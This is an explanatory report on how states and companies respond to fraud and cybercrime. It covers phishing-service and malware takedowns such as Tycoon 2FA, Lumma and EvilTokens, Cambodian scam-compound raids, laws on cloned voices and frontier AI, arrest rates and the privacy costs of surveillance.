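A refund repays the victim, but the criminal usually keeps what he took and can call somebody else the next day. A phone company can cut him off and a bank can close his account, but arresting him or seizing his servers and savings requires the legal power of a state.

### Shutting down Tycoon 2FA

Tycoon 2FA was a subscription service that let criminals run relay phishing without much technical skill. It supplied fake login pages and used what victims typed to log in to their real accounts. The service gave criminals access to nearly 100,000 organisations, according to an article on the website Piracy Monitor that closely follows a press release from Europol, the EU's police agency.

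On 4 March 2026 Europol announced that it had coordinated an operation against the service. Microsoft's *Defending the gates* (2026) explains that companies did much of the work. Microsoft obtained a federal court order in New York and used it to seize 330 web domains, which held the fake pages and the customers' control panels. Police in six European countries seized other equipment. Cloudflare took down parts of the service that American courts couldn't reach, and a non-profit group helped notify more than 200 computer emergency teams around the world.

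Nobody announced an arrest. Microsoft believes the main developer lives in Pakistan, and no Pakistani agency appears among the partners it lists.

The Tycoon2FA phishing service recovered within days of its takedown. CrowdStrike's *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown* reports that activity against the security company's customers fell to 25% of its earlier level on 4 and 5 March, then returned to normal. Some of the fake pages were on domains in use since 2025, which suggests that the takedown missed them.

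Microsoft's figures, from *Email threat landscape* (2026) and the following quarter's edition, cover a longer period and look much better. The March and April figures below are calculated from the percentage falls Microsoft gives.

| Period | Phishing emails linked to Tycoon 2FA |
|---|---|
| Average month, July to December 2025 | 15.1 million |
| February 2026 | 8.9 million |
| March | about 7.6 million |
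| April | about 5.9 million |
| May | 1.5 million |
| June | 1.2 million |
| July | about 21,000 |

The two companies' findings are compatible, because Microsoft's count also barely fell in March. The collapse came in May. Microsoft credits the operation, whose effect may plausibly have been delayed because the service lost Cloudflare's protection, which had made its pages harder to detect, and had to find new hosts. But the service's emails had already fallen by 41% between the second half of 2025 and February, before the seizures, and Microsoft is judging its own operation.

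Phishing as a whole continued. Microsoft detected 2.4 billion phishing emails in June and nearly 3 billion in September, by which time Tycoon 2FA had almost disappeared. Even at 15.1 million emails a month, the service would have made up less than 1% of either total. Microsoft's often-repeated statement that Tycoon 2FA made up 62% of the phishing it blocked in mid-2025 must therefore refer to a much narrower category of phishing.

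### Lumma came back twice

Lumma is malware that its makers rent to criminals, who use it to copy passwords and other browser data from infected computers. The US Justice Department said the FBI had identified at least 1.7 million such thefts. On 19 May 2025 the government seized two domains where Lumma's customers logged in. The administrators gave customers three new domains the next day, and the government seized those the day after. Microsoft took action against another 2,300 domains at the same time.

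Lumma's operators were rebuilding within weeks of the takedown, and by July the number of accounts they targeted was back to its usual level, according to Trend Micro's *Back to Business*. Lumma's developer wrote on a criminal forum that the authorities had twice wiped his server remotely but couldn't seize it because it was in a country outside their reach.

Trend Micro saw only a slight dip in Lumma's activity after the seizures in May 2025, but a marked decline that autumn, after somebody published the identities of its alleged core members. Many customers moved to the rival malware Vidar and StealC. But Lumma's activity picked up again from the week of 20 October, and Paganini (2026), in *LummaStealer activity spikes post-law enforcement disruption*, reported another security company's finding that it had rebounded.

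In June 2026 Europol and national police forces acted against StealC and two other malware services. They recovered 27 million stolen logins (Fadilpašić, 2026, *27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered*). Recovered logins help individuals even if the malware returns, because the police can pass them to services that warn the owners, as the FBI did when it gave 630 million passwords to Have I Been Pwned.

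### When the police can reach the operator

Some of the people who run these services live in countries whose police will arrest them. In July 2026, German and American authorities took down more than 200 servers belonging to Kratos, a phishing service with over 1,800 customers, and arrested its administrator, according to *Les autorités allemandes font tomber Kratos* (Claessens, 2026).

The September 2026 action against EvilTokens is the most relevant to AI. *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of 'Eviltokens' AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026) describes a service that used several AI models to write phishing emails, search hacked mailboxes, and suggest whom to impersonate. Microsoft linked it to more than 12,000 compromised mailboxes since February. Microsoft reported the service to London's Metropolitan Police in August, and officers arrested two men in September. Both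 are on bail while the investigation continues.

| Service | Authorities and companies seized or disabled | Arrests announced | Activity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lumma, May 2025 | About 2,300 domains | None | Back to usual levels by July |
| Tycoon 2FA, March 2026 | 330 domains and other equipment | None | Back within days, then a collapse from May |
| Outsider, June 2026 | Main servers, thousands of domains, about $100,000 | None | More than 700 new domains within a month |
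| Kratos, July 2026 | More than 200 servers | The administrator | Not known |
| EvilTokens, September 2026 | 50 websites, plus 150 domains | Two alleged operators | Not known |

Outsider sent text messages that appeared to come from banks, postal services and toll authorities. Mascellino (2026), in *Outsider Phishing Kit Survives Takedown With 700 New Pages*, reports that researchers had linked more than 10,000 domains to it before the takedown. If those domains date from the six months the researchers had been tracking it, Outsider was using about 1,700 new domains a month, so 700 new pages would be a fall of more than half.

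CrowdStrike argues that seizures work much better when police can also make arrests. This is likely, since a developer who is still free can rent new servers, but there isn't enough evidence yet from Kratos and EvilTokens to test it.

### Raids on scam compounds

Many investment and romance scams come from guarded compounds in South-East Asia, where people work through lists of targets. Traffickers have forced many of the workers to be there. Banks and phone companies cannot enter these compounds.

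Cambodia has reported the largest recent crackdown on scam operations. From July 2025 to October 2026 its authorities acted against 972 sites, sent 23,760 foreigners home, detained 5,032 suspects pending trial and froze over $300 million, according to Xinhua's *972 sites raided, 23,760 foreigners deported in Cambodia's anti-scam operations* (2026). They also revoked 18 casino licences.

These are the government's own figures, and there are reasons to doubt what they imply. In June 2026 Amnesty International reported that the government had intervened at only 24 of the 86 scam centres Amnesty had identified (AsiaOne, *Amnesty says Cambodia scam centres still operating despite crackdowns*, 2026). In late August Cambodia claimed that it no longer hosted any (Associated Press, *Cambodia claims it has wiped out online scam compounds*, 2026). At that point it said it had shut down more than 700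 (CNA, *Cambodia says it shut down over 700 cyberscam compounds*, 2026). If the later total counts the same kind of site, the authorities found up to about 270 more in the two months after that claim.

The number of people sent home is also hard to interpret. Some were trafficking victims who are now free, while others may have started scamming again in another country. The $300 million is less than 4% of what Americans alone reported losing to investment scams in 2025.

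American prosecutors have sought a far larger sum. In October 2025 they asked a court to confiscate about 127,000 bitcoin, then worth some $15 billion, from Chen Zhi, a businessman they accused of running forced-labour scam compounds in Cambodia. The US government already held the bitcoin. Cambodia arrested Chen in January 2026 and sent him to China.

Raids make human scammers more expensive, which gives their bosses another reason to replace them with AI. AI that calls or writes to victims doesn't need a guarded building, so future raids may find less.

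### What the law says about cloned voices

American regulators responded quickly to AI voices by applying an old law. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 bans most automated calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's consent. In February 2024, less than three weeks after the fake Biden message reached voters in New Hampshire, the FCC ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as artificial. People who get such calls without consenting can sue for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law deliberately.

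The ruling is useful against callers who can be identified, such as companies that sell by robocall. It does little for the grandfather, who doesn't know whom to sue, and the call he received was already fraud. In the Biden case, too, the authorities relied on other laws. The FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the message, $6 million for faking the number it came from, and a phone company that carried the calls paid $1 million. A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of the criminal charges in 2025.

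A rule from the US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has a similar gap. Since April 2024, the rule has let the FTC seek refunds and penalties in federal court from people who pose as a business or a government body, such as callers who pretend to work for a bank. It doesn't cover a caller who pretends to be the victim's granddaughter. The FTC proposed in February 2024 to extend the rule to the impersonation of individuals, but had not done so by the end of 2025.

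Two bills in Congress would go further. The NO FAKES Act would give people a legal right over digital copies of their voice and face, and make companies liable for products designed mainly to make unauthorised copies. The AI Fraud Deterrence Act would raise the maximum penalties for fraud committed with AI. Neither had passed by the end of 2025. The NO FAKES Act would probably matter more for the grandfather, because a voice-cloning firm can be found and sued.

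### What frontier-AI laws do for a scam victim

California, New York, Illinois and the EU have passed laws on the most powerful AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois adds yearly independent audits from 2028.

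These laws concern disasters. SB 53 covers theft by deception that an AI system commits without meaningful human oversight, but only if a single incident could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The losses in all the AI-related complaints that the FBI received in 2025 totalled $893 million. A gang could therefore rob thousands of grandparents with cloned voices without coming near the threshold. The California and New York laws also leave enforcement to the state, so they don't give victims a right to sue the developer.

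The EU's AI Act is somewhat broader. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, and the code of practice that many follow lists cyberattacks and harmful manipulation as such risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also requires firms that make synthetic audio to mark it so that software can recognise it, but criminals can use tools that leave the mark out.

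Ordinary people could still benefit indirectly from all four laws. If the laws lead a developer to fix a model that would otherwise help criminals break into companies, fewer customer records leak.

### Why copied models escape these duties

When a criminal uses a hosted model, every request passes through the developer's computers. A regulator can order the developer to change its filters, keep records or close accounts, and the change takes effect for all users at once. The police can ask who sent a particular request. Microsoft described OpenAI as an important partner in disrupting EvilTokens.

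The developer of an open-weight model cannot control copies that people have already downloaded, so those copies keep working even if a government fines the developer. A court could order a website to stop offering the files, but people who already have them can share them in other ways.

The law can still require a developer to test a model before release, or punish someone who uses it for fraud. Testing before release matters most because it can't be done properly afterwards. But testing is imperfect, since a tester must guess how strangers will alter the model. And a country's law doesn't bind a foreign developer who does no business there. Open models trail the best closed ones by just months, so a rule that covers only hosted models mostly delays criminals.

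### Warnings, reporting lines and lost money

Governments also run services that no single company has much reason to provide. Britain's NCSC asks people to forward suspicious emails and had received more than 40 million by spring 2025. It uses them to find fake websites and have them removed, so a report protects people who never hear about it. Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre, which opened in July 2023, collects reports from the public and passes information between banks, phone companies and police. Australian scam losses fell in 2024, before the country's new law, and the centre's work may explain part of the fall.

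Speed matters most when a victim has just paid. The FBI runs a team that asks banks to freeze money before the criminals can move it. In 2023 the team tried this in 3,008 cases and froze $538 million of the $758 million at stake, or 71%. But the FBI received about 880,000 complaints that year, so the team acted on roughly one in 290, mostly large, recent bank transfers, often by businesses. Victims should therefore call their bank first and report to the FBI the same day.

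### A letter about a "limited window"

On 27 August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other organisations warned that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread and sophisticated within months. Their open letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, argues that AI currently gives defenders a chance to fix old weaknesses before attackers find them. It has requests for four groups:

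- Every organisation should make cyber defence an immediate priority for its leaders and fix its most dangerous weaknesses.
- Security and technology companies should test defences against the newest AI, share what they learn and help hospitals, water companies and similar bodies install protection.
- Governments should coordinate defence across borders, pay for it where essential services can't, widen access to defensive AI and "impose costs on attackers".
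- AI developers should provide access to their models, funding, training and practical help.

Of the letter's requests to governments, punishing attackers is the only one that the other groups couldn't carry out themselves. The letter doesn't ask anything of households, or ask governments to place any binding duty on AI developers. Several of the signatories sell the defensive AI that it asks governments to provide. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) pointed out that the signatories made no commitments, set no deadlines and promised no particular investments.

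### How few cases end in an arrest

Third Way, an American think tank, estimated in *To Catch a Hacker* (2018) that fewer than three in 1,000 cyber incidents reported to the FBI led to an arrest. The estimate is old and based on incomplete records, but American police clear roughly one in seven property crimes, a far higher rate.

At that rate, longer sentences deter very little. With a 0.3% chance of arrest, a 20-year sentence works out to about 22 days in prison per crime on average. Doubling the sentence adds another 22 days. Catching 3% of offenders instead would raise the average to 219 days without changing the law.

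A prolific criminal can be much more likely to be caught than the rate per crime suggests. If each of 500 frauds carried an independent 0.3% chance of arrest, he would have a 78% chance of being arrested at least once. But the chances aren't independent, because they all depend on where he is. A man in London who defrauds 500 people may well go to prison, while one in a country that won't cooperate can defraud 50,000 with almost no risk. AI makes this worse, because cloned voices and fluent translation make it easier for criminals in such countries to defraud people abroad.

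Small losses rarely justify an investigation. If a fraudster takes $300 from each of 10,000 people in 30 countries, no police force sees more than a small part of a $3 million crime. Shared reporting systems help investigators connect the cases, but someone still has to lead the investigation.

### The price in privacy

A state could go beyond warnings and order phone companies to check every call for cloned voices. Machines would then analyse everyone's private conversations, including calls to doctors, lawyers and journalists, and most alarms would be false. Once such a system exists, a later government can use it to listen for something else. Calls on apps such as WhatsApp are encrypted from one phone to the other, so a government would have to weaken that encryption, which would also help thieves, or put the check on the phones. A check that runs on the phone, sends nothing out and can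 be switched off by the owner avoids much of this, but it doesn't protect people who switch it off.

Another proposal is to tie phone numbers or online accounts to official identity documents, so that police can trace a scammer. Criminals can get around this by using stolen phones, foreign numbers or lines that other people registered for them. Mexico made people register their mobile numbers in 2009, largely to fight extortion and kidnapping calls. It repealed the requirement about three years later, after an assessment found that it hadn't helped prevent or solve those crimes. Mexico brought registration back in 2026.

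Registration also creates a store of personal records that thieves can target. From 2007, South Korea required people to verify their identity before posting on large websites. In 2011 intruders stole the details of about 35 million users from one company, and the following year the country's Constitutional Court struck the law down. The law was meant to reduce abusive comments, so it isn't a direct test of fraud prevention, but the risk of a leak would be the same. Like the shoe-shop customer, those users could not protect records they had been obliged to hand over.

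### The case for a smaller role

People who want the state to do less can point to its record. It has little control over criminals abroad, so most of the burden of new rules falls on customers and firms at home that did nothing wrong. Official advice also goes out of date. In 2003, NIST advised people to use complicated passwords and change them often, and millions followed rules that made their passwords more predictable. Bill Burr, who wrote the advice, said in 2017 that he regretted much of it, and NIST now forbids services to require either practice. Passkeys, by contrast, came mainly from industry.

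Governments can even supply the tools for attacks. The NSA kept a Windows flaw secret so that it could exploit it. Somebody stole and published the agency's attack program, and in May 2017 criminals built it into WannaCry, malware that locked computers in some 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. On this view, the state should fix its own systems, catch the criminals it can and leave the rest to companies that lose customers when they fail.

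The last step of that argument is weak, because companies often don't lose customers when they fail. Customers couldn't see Meta disband the team that had reduced scam advertising from China, and they had no easy way to punish the company for it. Companies also depend on the state for their most forceful measures. According to Greig, EvilTokens was the fortieth service or network that Microsoft's crime unit has disrupted with a court's permission. Microsoft couldn't have arrested the two men itself.

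Burr's example is a good reason for governments not to prescribe methods, but it is a weaker argument against a rule like Britain's, which determines who pays for a fraud and lets the banks decide how to prevent it. Such a rule works only if the state can make a company pay. It can make the grandfather's bank pay, but the caller may be in a country whose police won't look for him.
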